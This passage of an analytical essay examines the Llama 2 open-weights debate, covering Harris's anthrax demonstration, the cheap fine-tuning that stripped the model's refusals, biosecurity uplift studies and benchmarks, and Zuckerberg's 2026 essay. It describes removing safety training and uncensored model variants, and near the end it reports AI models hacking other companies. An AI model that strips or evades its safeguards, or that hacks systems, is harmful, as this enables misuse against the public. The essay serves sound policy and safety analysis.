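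Harris presented this evidence on 13 September 2023, at a closed forum on AI in Washington. More than 20 executives and advocates attended, including Mark Zuckerberg. The forum was the first of nine that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held that autumn because he did not think ordinary committee hearings were enough, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023).

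The Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Press Herald, that Harris told the meeting his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 in a few hours for $800, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon when prompted. Two anonymous sources told the Post that Zuckerberg hit back by saying the same instructions were already online for anyone to look up.

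Business Insider then reported more detail from three people, also unnamed. One person familiar with the forum and two senators who attended said that the weapon was anthrax and that Llama 2 had given a detailed walkthrough. According to the senators, Zuckerberg said people could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris replied that they could not, and that even if they could, it would be less detailed than Llama 2's.

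The Post reports that the team first removed the model's safety controls, while Business Insider mentions only "some prompting" in its account of the demonstration. The team may well have done both. If prompting alone was enough, Meta's safety training had failed in the model as released, but if the team removed that training first, the demonstration shows only what a determined user could do after downloading the model.

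Harris told the Post in a statement that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'". Five days after the forum, he and his co-founder Aza Raskin discussed what it was like to criticise Meta's language model in front of Zuckerberg, in the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023). So Harris certainly made the criticism, but only anonymous sources reported the mention of anthrax and Zuckerberg's exact reply. Meta declined to comment to either outlet.

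The forum was a poor place to test the claim. Individual senators could not ask questions during the morning session, and Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to reporters about this. One senator told Business Insider that the exchange caught people's attention, but the forum then moved straight to the next speaker. By these accounts, nobody pressed Harris on whether the instructions would have worked.

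### Whether the instructions would have worked

Harris was right that the safety controls could be removed cheaply, and his figure of $800 was, if anything, high. That October, *BadLlama* reported that researchers had removed them from the 13-billion-parameter chat model for under $200 while preserving its general abilities, according to the notes to *The Promise and Peril of Open Source AI* (2023), a later Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers.

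In his prepared text for the same forum, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Zuckerberg had described Meta's safeguards, including choosing the training data, red-teaming, fine-tuning, and filters that cloud companies could add to the systems "most people will actually use". This may fairly describe how most people are protected, but Harris was worried about the others. Of these safeguards, only the choice of training data is hard for someone who downloads the model to get round, because it limits the information the model contains as well as the answers it will give.

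It is much less clear that the altered model was dangerous. A language model that no longer refuses requests will produce confident-sounding instructions for almost anything, including subjects on which it is unreliable. If, to use invented numbers, a procedure has 20 steps and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it will get the whole procedure right only about 12% of the time. A beginner can't tell which steps are wrong, and people with enough expertise to find the errors have less need of the model.

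If the model got each step right 99% of the time, the whole procedure would be right about 82% of the time. A fairly small improvement in a model could therefore make a useless guide dangerous, which is a reason to worry about Llama 2's successors even if Llama 2 gave Harris's engineers nonsense.

There is some reason to think the instructions they got were incomplete or wrong. Seven weeks earlier, Amodei had testified that even the best AI systems gave only incomplete and unreliable help with biological weapons, and those systems were well ahead of Llama 2. If Llama 2 gave correct instructions anyway, they were most likely already common in the public text Meta trained it on, in which case Zuckerberg's retort was mostly right.

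Amodei's testimony doesn't necessarily contradict Harris's claim, though. Harris may have meant only that Llama 2 gave some of the instructions.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #10* described research with a similar finding. The researchers wrote that language models could not yet provide full instructions for causing a pandemic, and they did not attribute this to the models' safeguards. If the models lacked the knowledge, removing their safeguards would not supply it. But anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so someone could do serious harm with it without being able to start a pandemic. The same newsletter mentions the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and injured 17.

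### Information that is already online

Zuckerberg's retort raises the question of marginal risk, the harm people could do with a released model that they couldn't already do with the internet, other models or other tools. If a model only repeats what a search engine would find, its marginal risk could be close to zero, even if the text looks alarming.

But information can be online and still be hard to use. Someone might have to find it in a dozen places, work out which sources are reliable, put the steps in order and notice what is missing. A capable and patient attacker could do this without help, but many would-be attackers lack the skill and patience, and a model that collects the information for them could remove a real obstacle. The model can also answer follow-up questions, and if it runs on the attacker's own computer, it leaves no search history with Google.

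This reply to Zuckerberg is good, but it depends on the model collecting the information correctly. Someone reading a web page can see whether it comes from a textbook or from a stranger on a forum. Llama 2 would present both in the same confident tone and might include made-up information, so a beginner could be worse off using it than a search engine. Even with a correct guide, an attacker would still have to get the materials and do the practical work.

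Business Insider also spoke to two people familiar with Meta, who said the result was unsurprising. One of them said that any language model above a certain size would do the same unless its developer deliberately limited it, as companies did for products such as ChatGPT. This makes it easier to believe that Harris's team got the text he described. It also suggests that Llama 2 had no special knowledge, and that it differed from ChatGPT in how easily people could remove the limits.

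### What a fair test would have needed

Harris's team could have settled much of this without publishing anything dangerous by showing its transcripts to a few specialists in confidence and asking them to mark each step as right, wrong or missing. Ideally, the specialists would also have marked answers from other sources, without knowing where each answer came from.

A comparison would have mattered even more. Researchers could give one group the altered Llama 2 and ordinary internet access, give a similar group only internet access, and set both the same task and time limit. The difference between the groups' results is called uplift. The task would have to be a written plan or a harmless laboratory exercise that needs similar skills, since nobody should practise on a real weapon. A third group with a hosted model such as GPT-3.5 would show whether Llama 2 added anything to what people could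 already use.

The team would also have to say how many times it tried. Getting a good answer on the first attempt is very different from picking the best of 200, particularly if only an expert could have picked it. The press accounts of Harris's demonstration don't mention the number of attempts or any expert review, and they include no comparison with a search engine beyond the argument about YouTube.

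The demonstration is good evidence that Llama 2 would discuss biological weapons once someone had removed its refusals, but it does little to show that the model would have helped anyone make one.

### Fraud, propaganda and pornography

Everyday harms require much less of a model. A fake plea for money can contain mistakes and still work if a few of the people who receive it believe it. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Zuckerberg about such harms, listing spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment, in a letter published as the US Senate's *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023). Their letter was about the first LLaMA, since Llama 2 had not yet been released.

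Peter Park, the MIT researcher quoted in the protesters' press notice, also directed the advocacy group StakeOut.AI. In the first sentence of his statement, which insideHPC printed, he said that people were already misusing "widely released AI models" for non-consensual pornography, hateful content and graphic violence. His second sentence, about fraud and propaganda, was a prediction.

Only the second sentence names Llama 2, and it is a forecast. The first is about the present, but it covers every widely released model, including image generators. Llama 2 produces only text. Someone could use it to write a sexual story about a real person, which may well be cruel and harmful, but it cannot turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude. People do that with image generators, several of which were also free to download.

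The difference matters because faked sexual images were among the clearest harms of openly released AI in 2023, but they are not evidence about what Llama 2 did. They show that some people will misuse models they can download, and they are a good reason to ask whether a company should publish an image model's weights. Hateful text is more relevant to Llama 2, because the base model was not trained to refuse to write it.

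Park's forecast was reasonable, given the scam email that Meta's early chat model wrote and Bengio's warning about cheap internet trolls. But scammers and propagandists were already operating before Llama 2, and writing the message is only part of their work. They also need lists of targets, accounts that don't get blocked and, for fraud, a way to collect the money. Llama 2 could have saved them time, especially if they wanted thousands of different messages or wrote poorly in their victims' language. The marginal risk depends on how much it saved them, which Park did not try to estimate in the statement.

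### Chinese military research

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article from November 2024, documented a more specific case. It described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions on military subjects and called the result ChatBIT. They wanted it to help gather and process intelligence, and hoped to explore later uses in strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

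Meta's rules forbid military use, and its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised. ChatBIT is therefore a documented breach of Meta's terms by people the American government would not want to help. A commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that ChatBIT's possible effect on security was a reason for countries to watch military uses of open models more closely.

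ChatBIT's makers said it did better than some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put it into service. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, pointed out that the researchers had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue, a "drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of text fragments that go into most models. That comparison is a bit misleading. Starting from Llama is useful because Meta has already done the expensive training, and a small amount of extra data can change a model's behaviour a good deal. Meta's own safety training began with only a few thousand examples. Pineau also doubted that the researchers had added many new capabilities, which was a more reasonable objection, since they had published little evidence of any.

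ChatBIT may not have come from Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang call the model Llama 2 but say that Meta released it in February 2023, when the first LLaMA came out. The Japan Times (2024) ran a version of the report that refers to "an earlier Llama 2 13B" and gives no date in that sentence. Both generations included a 13B model. If the researchers used the first one, ChatBIT is better evidence about the leak of that model than about the decision to publish Llama 2.

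In a second paper covered by the Reuters report, two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state company that the US government has linked to the Chinese military, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic interference in air combat. Pomfret and Pang also mention a paper on using Llama to process data for the police, but don't say which version.

According to GZERO Media, Meta said it had taken action against ChatBIT's developers, without specifying what, and called the role of one outdated American model "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Meta had an interest in playing down the model's role, but China had many AI laboratories of its own by then, and its military researchers would probably have found another model to start from. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he saw no way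 of keeping China "out of the cookie jar".

### How far the record supports the claim

Reuters could report on the Chinese work because the researchers had published papers about it. Fraudsters don't publicize their work, Meta can't see their requests to the model, and their emails carry no mark showing which model wrote them. A shortage of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that everyday misuse was rare. It isn't evidence that misuse was common either, and the burden of proof was on the critics who said Llama 2 was already causing or enabling serious harm.

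The claim goes well beyond the evidence for biological weapons. Harris did not say that anyone had used Llama 2 in an attack, or show that its instructions were correct or hard to find elsewhere. Llama 2 plausibly helped some people who were already committing fraud or spreading propaganda to do more of it. The military papers show that Meta could not keep its model away from users it had explicitly banned, but not that those users gained anything important from it.

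Harris complained to the Post that Meta had decided for everyone what was safe. His objection would hold even if Llama 2 turned out to be harmless, because the people a mistake would have hurt had no say in the decision.

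## The case for open release and the critics' replies

Meta's executives and other supporters of open models gave several reasons in 2023 for publishing weights. Some only answer critics like Harris, who thought Llama 2 was already dangerous. Others, if sound, would also justify publishing much stronger models.

### Warnings about models that do not exist

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister of Britain, defended Llama 2 on BBC radio the day after its release. He said that many of the warnings about human extinction concerned models that could think for themselves and reproduce, which did not yet exist. He said Meta's models fell far short of that and were in many ways "quite stupid" (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually ‘quite stupid’*). He described them as gigantic auto-fill tools that guess the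 next word.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who co-chaired a British government review of AI, had compared open models to "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Clegg called this "complete hyperbole", according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023). He also said that Meta's system could not even generate images, let alone "build a bio weapon", according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline.

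Clegg was probably right about Llama 2. But Hall had also asked how governments could regulate open models and whether the industry could be trusted to regulate itself, and the weakness of one model doesn't settle either question.

Many people who made the precedent argument agreed with him about Llama 2, so his point does not rebut it. Richard Ngo, commenting under Elmore's announcement, expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm "by a significant margin". To answer Ngo, Meta would have had to say at what point it would stop releasing models.

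In his prepared remarks to the Senate forum in September 2023, Zuckerberg said that Meta's leaders were not "zealots" about openness, that they did not open everything, and that they would "reconsider" if AI systems got close to superintelligence. That is very late to start reconsidering. The model Amodei feared, one that could fill in the missing steps in making a biological weapon, would need to be very good at some parts of biology but could be mediocre at most other things, so Meta could have released it without reaching Zuckerberg's condition.

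Clegg also said the industry was not "at a T-junction" where firms could choose whether to open their models (The Independent's *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*). Other developers were already publishing theirs, so withholding Llama 2 would not have kept open models off the internet. But Meta could still choose whether to open its own model, and LeCun later recalled that its leaders had debated every week whether Llama 2 should be open (French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*).

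### Whether outside scrutiny makes models safer

In the same remarks, Zuckerberg said people generally accept that open-source software is more secure because more people can look for problems and share the fixes. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a broader version of this argument, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, on 31 October 2023, the day after the White House issued an executive order on AI (New America). More than 1,800 people signed it, including LeCun and Pineau of Meta and the security expert Bruce Schneier.

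The signatories conceded that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that tight proprietary control was the only way to protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Few of Meta's more careful critics held that view. Seger and colleagues, for example, thought open release had done more good than harm for most software and AI. The signatories also said they had different views on how developers should manage and release open models, so signing did not commit anyone to defending Meta's policy.

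Scrutiny helps people find flaws. Researchers were able to strip the safety training from Llama 2-Chat in October 2023 because Meta had published the weights, and their results showed how fragile the model's refusals were. But sharing a fix helps less with a language model than with ordinary software because, as Seger and colleagues had warned, people planning harm can keep the old version.

This is a good argument for publishing a weak model, since developers can learn from its failures while they do little damage. It also partly answers the precedent argument, because what developers learn should improve later decisions. It doesn't justify publishing a model that could do serious harm, because outsiders would find the problem after copies had spread.

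### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun accepted that some people would use AI badly, but he expected well-behaved systems to stop them. He told the journalist Billy Perrigo in an interview that AI systems would be subservient because people set their goals, and that nobody would want to buy one with a drive to dominate. When Perrigo asked what would happen if a human gave an AI that drive, LeCun replied that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do. Elmore had attacked this idea in the protesters' press notice.

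If LeCun is right, the precedent argument is much weaker, because the good systems would get stronger along with the bad ones. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of openly released AI. LeCun replied that people in the United States can buy a gun anywhere. But American police rely on having more people, legal powers and a good deal of equipment that the public can't buy.

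If everyone downloads the same model, the defenders' copy is no smarter than the attacker's. A bank or a government can run many more copies than a lone criminal, which may be enough to protect it. It could also use a better, unpublished model, but its defence would then depend on someone keeping that model's weights private.

How well this works also depends on the kind of attack. Suppose defenders stop 99% of 1,000 attacks, so ten get through. That would be an excellent result against phishing emails, but with engineered diseases it would mean ten outbreaks. Barnett seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote under Elmore's announcement that terrorists could use Meta's models to "asymmetrically harm the world". An AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spread.

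### Concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the most developed case that closed AI is itself dangerous. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) attacked *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google. Howard's essay is dated 10 July, eight days before Llama 2 came out, so it was not a defence of that release.

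Howard observes that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool is harmless, whether it is a pen, a computer or a language model. A company that must guarantee safety, he argues, has to keep the model to itself and offer the public a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The people inside the company then have far more power than its customers, because they can retrain the model, study its workings and use it to build the next one.

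Howard expects that if AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get the full model. Some will steal it or bribe an employee. Others will train their own, which he thought cost about $100 million, or seek jobs at the companies and government departments that control access. He expects the rich and ruthless to succeed, leaving everyone else with the restricted version.

He says strict rules would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI progress levels off, but could be disastrous if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. Unlike Clegg, he therefore argues from the critics' assumption that later models will be much more capable.

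Other supporters of open models have since made similar arguments. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source was necessary to keep power from being concentrated in a few companies (Fortune (2025)). On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun called this concentration "a much bigger danger than everything else" because a few companies would control most of the information people see (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons but objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who may work on the most advanced systems and what research they may pursue.

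The worked example of three releases leaves out the harm from concentrated power. There, publishing the third model does 9 units of net harm and withholding it does none. If withholding it would leave a few companies with power over everyone else, and that would do more than 9 units of harm, publishing would be the lesser evil, provided it prevented that concentration. This makes Howard's argument the most serious reply to the precedent argument.

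Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the Centre for the Governance of AI's report, thinks the choice is less stark. She told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, that the discussion is often only about some of the most capable models, and that a developer can keep a model closed at first while it studies the effects. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, also reject a choice between a few dominant laboratories and powerful open models without adequate oversight. A temporary delay for the strongest models would concentrate power much less than a permanent ban on open release. But a company can keep extending the delay, and Howard would have reason to worry about who decides when it ends.

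Howard's historical comparisons are less convincing. He asks what would happen if everyone had the full power of AI, as earlier reformers asked what would happen if everyone had education and the vote. But a voter with terrible ideas still gets only one vote, while someone with terrible ideas and a model that can explain how to make a pathogen might kill thousands of people, however well everyone else behaves. Howard would deal with this by regulating harmful uses and securing places such as chemical laboratories. He writes that if a benchtop DNA printer could make something dangerous, fixing all such printers would be a big job, but smaller than restricting all the world's computers. That may be true, but it is a reason to secure the printers before publishing the model.

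It is also unclear how much power Meta gave away with Llama 2. People who downloaded the model could alter it however they liked, but very few could afford to train its successor. Meta alone decided when to publish, what to include and whether to release another model. Its licence also required the largest technology companies to get Meta's permission to use Llama 2. When Harris complained that Meta had decided for the whole world what was safe, he too was objecting to concentrated power.

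### Research that needs the weights

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its own language models, has long supported open weights. Two of its researchers, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, signed Mozilla's statement, whose first aim was to speed up understanding of AI's risks and harms by enabling independent research. In August 2024, EleutherAI joined Mozilla and Hugging Face in commenting on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Mozilla (2024) warned that the bill could seriously harm open-source development.

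A researcher who uses a model through an API sees little beyond the text it produces. With the weights, the researcher can examine what happens inside the model, alter it and see what changes. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, even if the company has stopped offering it. Howard adds that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic justify building advanced models by saying that nobody can properly understand the risks without access to the best ones. If they are right, outside researchers need that access too.

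Many safety researchers accept most of this, but reply that a company can give researchers the weights without releasing them to everyone, in one of the ways Seger and colleagues suggested. Public release does stop a company from favouring the researchers who suit it, and that seems worth a lot for a model as weak as Llama 2.

The case for open release is harder to make for stronger models. Researchers can learn a great deal about refusals from Llama 2, but to study a dangerous ability that only a more capable model has, they would need access to that model, which would be riskiest to release to everyone.

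### Whether Meta was the right target

Some people who took the dangers of AI seriously thought Elmore had chosen the wrong company to protest against. A commenter called Prometheus wrote under Elmore's announcement that the other three major AI companies talked about safety while pursuing "a reckless agenda" of building AI of almost unlimited ability as fast as possible. Prometheus argued that Meta dismissed safety concerns but lagged behind the others and was not moving at "breakneck speed".

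Prometheus suspected that effective altruists were hostile to Meta because the other three companies had used the movement for their own benefit, for example by hiring its talent. Prometheus gave no evidence for this in the comment, and funding could have made effective altruists friendlier to Meta, since Linch thought some of the movement's money came indirectly from the company. Elmore also planned to protest at one of Meta's rivals, OpenAI, next.

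Other readers of the announcement thought that open models might make AI safer overall. Researchers would have stronger models for studying alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Customers who used a free model would also stop paying OpenAI and Google, leaving the two companies with less money to build their next models. But openness also helps outsiders find faster ways to train and run models, and the two companies can copy those improvements. Competition from a free model might also push them to develop better models faster so that they have something worth charging for.

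Three years later, free models had not destroyed the leaders' business. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were increasingly making money by controlling access to their most capable systems. This doesn't disprove the argument, because they might have made even more without open competitors.

One reader worried that the protest might make companies with more advanced, closed models seem responsible by comparison, because most people see giving something away as generous.

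Whether Meta was the right target depends on the danger in question. The companies building the most advanced AI matter most to people worried about losing control of it, and Meta was not in the lead. But if the worry is misuse, a somewhat weaker model that anyone can alter may be more dangerous than a stronger one behind filters. One reply to readers who raised Meta's lag was the precedent argument, that Meta would continue to share weights as its models became more powerful.

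### Zuckerberg's 2026 essay

On 10 August 2026, as Meta resumed publishing some of its models' weights, it published Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He told reporters he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

In 2023, Zuckerberg said that getting close to superintelligence would make Meta reconsider its approach. In 2026, he no longer argued that the models were too weak to worry about. He expected people to be using superintelligence within a few years, and he saw this as a reason to spread AI as widely as possible. He thought the most dangerous course was for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

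He did not promise to publish every model. Much of the access he describes would come through free or cheap agents, which a company can provide without releasing weights. But he did not name any ability that would lead Meta to withhold a model. He said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. This could be a real limit, but the essay does not include the criteria, and Zuckerberg acknowledges in it that Meta's founder controls the company.

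His main argument is a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He argues similarly about cybersecurity that a single holder of superintelligence could break into almost anything, while universal access would let people fix every system.

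The thought experiment works well for contests in which each side's tools roughly cancel out the other's. Zuckerberg doesn't apply it to biology, where it would work poorly because a second superintelligent biologist does not cancel out the first one's pathogen. He instead asks for humility, writing that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem. He wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster, and he would change strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

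Waiting for the first bad case is reasonable with a hosted model, but not with published weights, because Meta could not recall them. This was the protesters' main point in 2023, and the essay doesn't answer it.

Zuckerberg fills a gap in LeCun's argument with two ideas, both of which depend on somebody having the best models before everyone else does. He says defenders will have more computing power than attackers and sometimes "more advanced models as well". He also proposes that laboratories give the government copies of new models partway through training, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished version.

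He responds to the danger of AI escaping human control by arguing that billions of people will adopt agents only if they trust them, so adoption on that scale would mean developers had solved alignment. But people can trust an agent that doesn't deserve it. An agent could behave well for years while planning meals and answering emails, and this would be little evidence of what it would do with more power.

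Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asked why Meta thought that it, or anyone, could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Aguirre said Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to pause advanced AI development.

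This objection to the essay is strong, because giving everyone a superintelligent agent gives people more power only if they can control their agents. But it applies equally to closed models, so someone could accept it as an argument for a pause without thinking that Meta's weights were a special problem. A pause would also need governments strong enough to enforce it, and Howard had warned in 2023 about giving anyone that much control over computing.

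Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, criticised the essay but agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI was important. He told Chan and Ortutay that people would need it to protect things like voting systems from AI-assisted hacking. But he thought that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta. The company's record partly supports this suspicion. Zuckerberg's essay defends training one model on another's output, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", but the Llama 2 licence had forbidden people to use the model's output to improve a different language model.

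Zuckerberg's argument about closed laboratories applies to Anthropic, which said it did not support a ban on open-weight models but wanted stronger safety testing for more capable releases, according to eWeek. This demand is narrower than the one protesters made in 2023, and it fits the precedent argument better because a model as weak as Llama 2 could pass such testing.

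## Evidence on whether open models help people cause mass harm

The month after the protest, researchers from MIT and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a more careful version of the demonstration that Tristan Harris had described to senators. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to find out how to obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. They chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so anyone who copied the exercise to try to start a pandemic would probably fail.

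Some participants knew no biology and others were graduate students in it. They had one to three hours with two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The researchers called the first "Base", although it was Llama 2-Chat with Meta's safety training intact, not the base model. They called the second "Spicy". Outside developers had spent about $200 fine-tuning it to stop refusing requests. The researchers then spent about $20 more training it on virology papers, which made no noticeable difference.

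Participants had to say openly that they wanted to kill people, which no real attacker would do. The researchers required this because they were interested in future models, whose refusals might be nearly perfect, and they couldn't test those. Even Llama 2-Chat would refuse requests this blatant, so it could stand in for a well-protected future model. The altered copy would show what happens once somebody removes the protection.

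Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely. Llama 2-Chat almost always refused to help them, while the altered model nearly always tried to. No participant got enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close, and several learned that someone with the right laboratory skills could obtain it. The altered model also made up papers and facts, which wasted much of the participants' time. When the researchers used the altered model themselves, they got all the key information in under an hour, but they already knew which answers to ignore.

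Gopal and colleagues concluded that openly releasing current models was arguably not yet harmful on balance, but that openly releasing future models would be. They wanted developers who publish weights to be liable for any resulting catastrophe and to carry insurance against it. So the study closest to the protest made the precedent argument, but its results don't support the stronger claim that Llama 2 could already help a beginner obtain a pandemic virus.

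### The missing comparison group

Biological weapons were becoming a standard reason for caution about open models. Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons" in a November 2023 speech, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. Some people thought the evidence for this risk was poor.

*Propaganda or Science*, an essay on LessWrong, checked the biological sources that Seger and colleagues had cited in their report and found none of them convincing. It argued that banning powerful open models on these grounds, which Seger and colleagues had not proposed, should require evidence that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of this information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If nearly all the difficulty lies in the materials or the laboratory work, even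 a model that explains everything perfectly removes very little of it. Governments, for example, prevent people from building atomic bombs by controlling uranium, without needing to censor physics textbooks.

Nobody in the hackathon worked with only the internet, so we can't tell whether the altered model helped people more than a search engine would have.

Gopal and colleagues expected some of this criticism. They wrote that they were not claiming the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that a model makes it easier to use and makes a project seem feasible, which affects what people attempt. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group to test it.

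One of the study's authors replied in the comments under the essay that the team had discussed an internet-only group beforehand and decided against it. The author agreed that including one would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the results did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the author still thought the conclusion about future models was right.

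That was a fair concession, but it means the hackathon adds little evidence. The experiment confirmed that people can remove a model's refusals, which other teams showed the same month. The claim that later models would know enough to be dangerous was a forecast, and the results from the 17 participants did little to support it.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this kind of criticism into a method. They wanted anyone who warns about open models to estimate the marginal risk, and they divided the job into six steps. Applied to the hackathon, the steps look like this:

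1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would attack, with what resources, and how. Gopal and colleagues did this, with an attacker who wants a pandemic virus and gets advice from an altered model.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Ask how likely such an attack is without open models. Gopal and colleagues cited an estimate that up to 30,000 researchers already have the skills to assemble an influenza virus, but this isn't an estimate of how likely an attack is.
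3. **List the existing defences.** These include vaccines, immunity and the checks that some companies make before selling synthetic DNA.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Compare people who have the open model with people who have the internet or a hosted model. This is the step for which the hackathon needed a comparison group.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.** Stricter checks on DNA orders might be enough, or they might not.
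6. **State the assumptions.** The main one here is that later models will make fewer mistakes.

Kapoor and colleagues judged that the hackathon study identified a threat but left out the existing risk, the marginal risk and the ease of defence. Six of the seven studies they assessed, on subjects from scams to disinformation, were incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but can't show on its own that open models have made the world more dangerous.

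Several of the people who wrote the framework, including Joelle Pineau of Meta, worked for organisations that publish or promote open models. But when the group applied the framework to faked sexual images, they found that open image generators had added considerable risk and that society had few good defences.

The framework has acknowledged limits. It doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Its results also depend heavily on the baseline, since a model that adds nothing to what people can do with other models may still add a great deal to what they could do with only a library.

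### The first controlled studies

Two studies from January 2024 included the comparison that the hackathon lacked. RAND, an American think tank, had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a p-value of 0.64 for the difference between their results, which was not statistically significant. If the model had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

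OpenAI ran a trial with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the PhDs with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies as evidence that language models had not significantly increased access to the information needed for an attack. They were right at the time, although a study of 15 teams can detect only a very large effect. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* still concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns, and it recommended studying the whole chain of steps from an idea to a released pathogen.

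These results are now mainly of historical interest because RAND and OpenAI tested models much weaker than those of 2025 and 2026.

### What the models know

In April 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test. They worked with 57 expert virologists to write its 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. Several models did better than most of the experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

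These were hosted models, but open ones caught up. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, and compared it with 12 other open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the best of them correctly answered 56.4% of the text questions in a newer version of the virology test, while experts correctly answered 21.1%. All 13 models beat the human benchmark on a similar test about dangerous human pathogens.

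Test scores have become a crude measure, though. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the questions in such tests are no longer informative about new models. The recent gains came mostly on the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real-world risk.

A model that knows more than a virologist could still be useless to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or which answers to trust. This was the main problem in the hackathon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 57 novices worked on computer-based biology problems, some with only the internet and some also with the leading models of 2025. Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, so the increase in accuracy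 is a little smaller.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with 2025 models | Expert benchmark | Best open model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31% | 61% |

The last two columns come from Reflection AI, which may have used newer versions of the tests than the novices took, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, novices with a model reached about the level of experts on these questions, and the best open models scored higher on their own. The exception was a longer written task in virology, on which novices did about as well without a model as with one.

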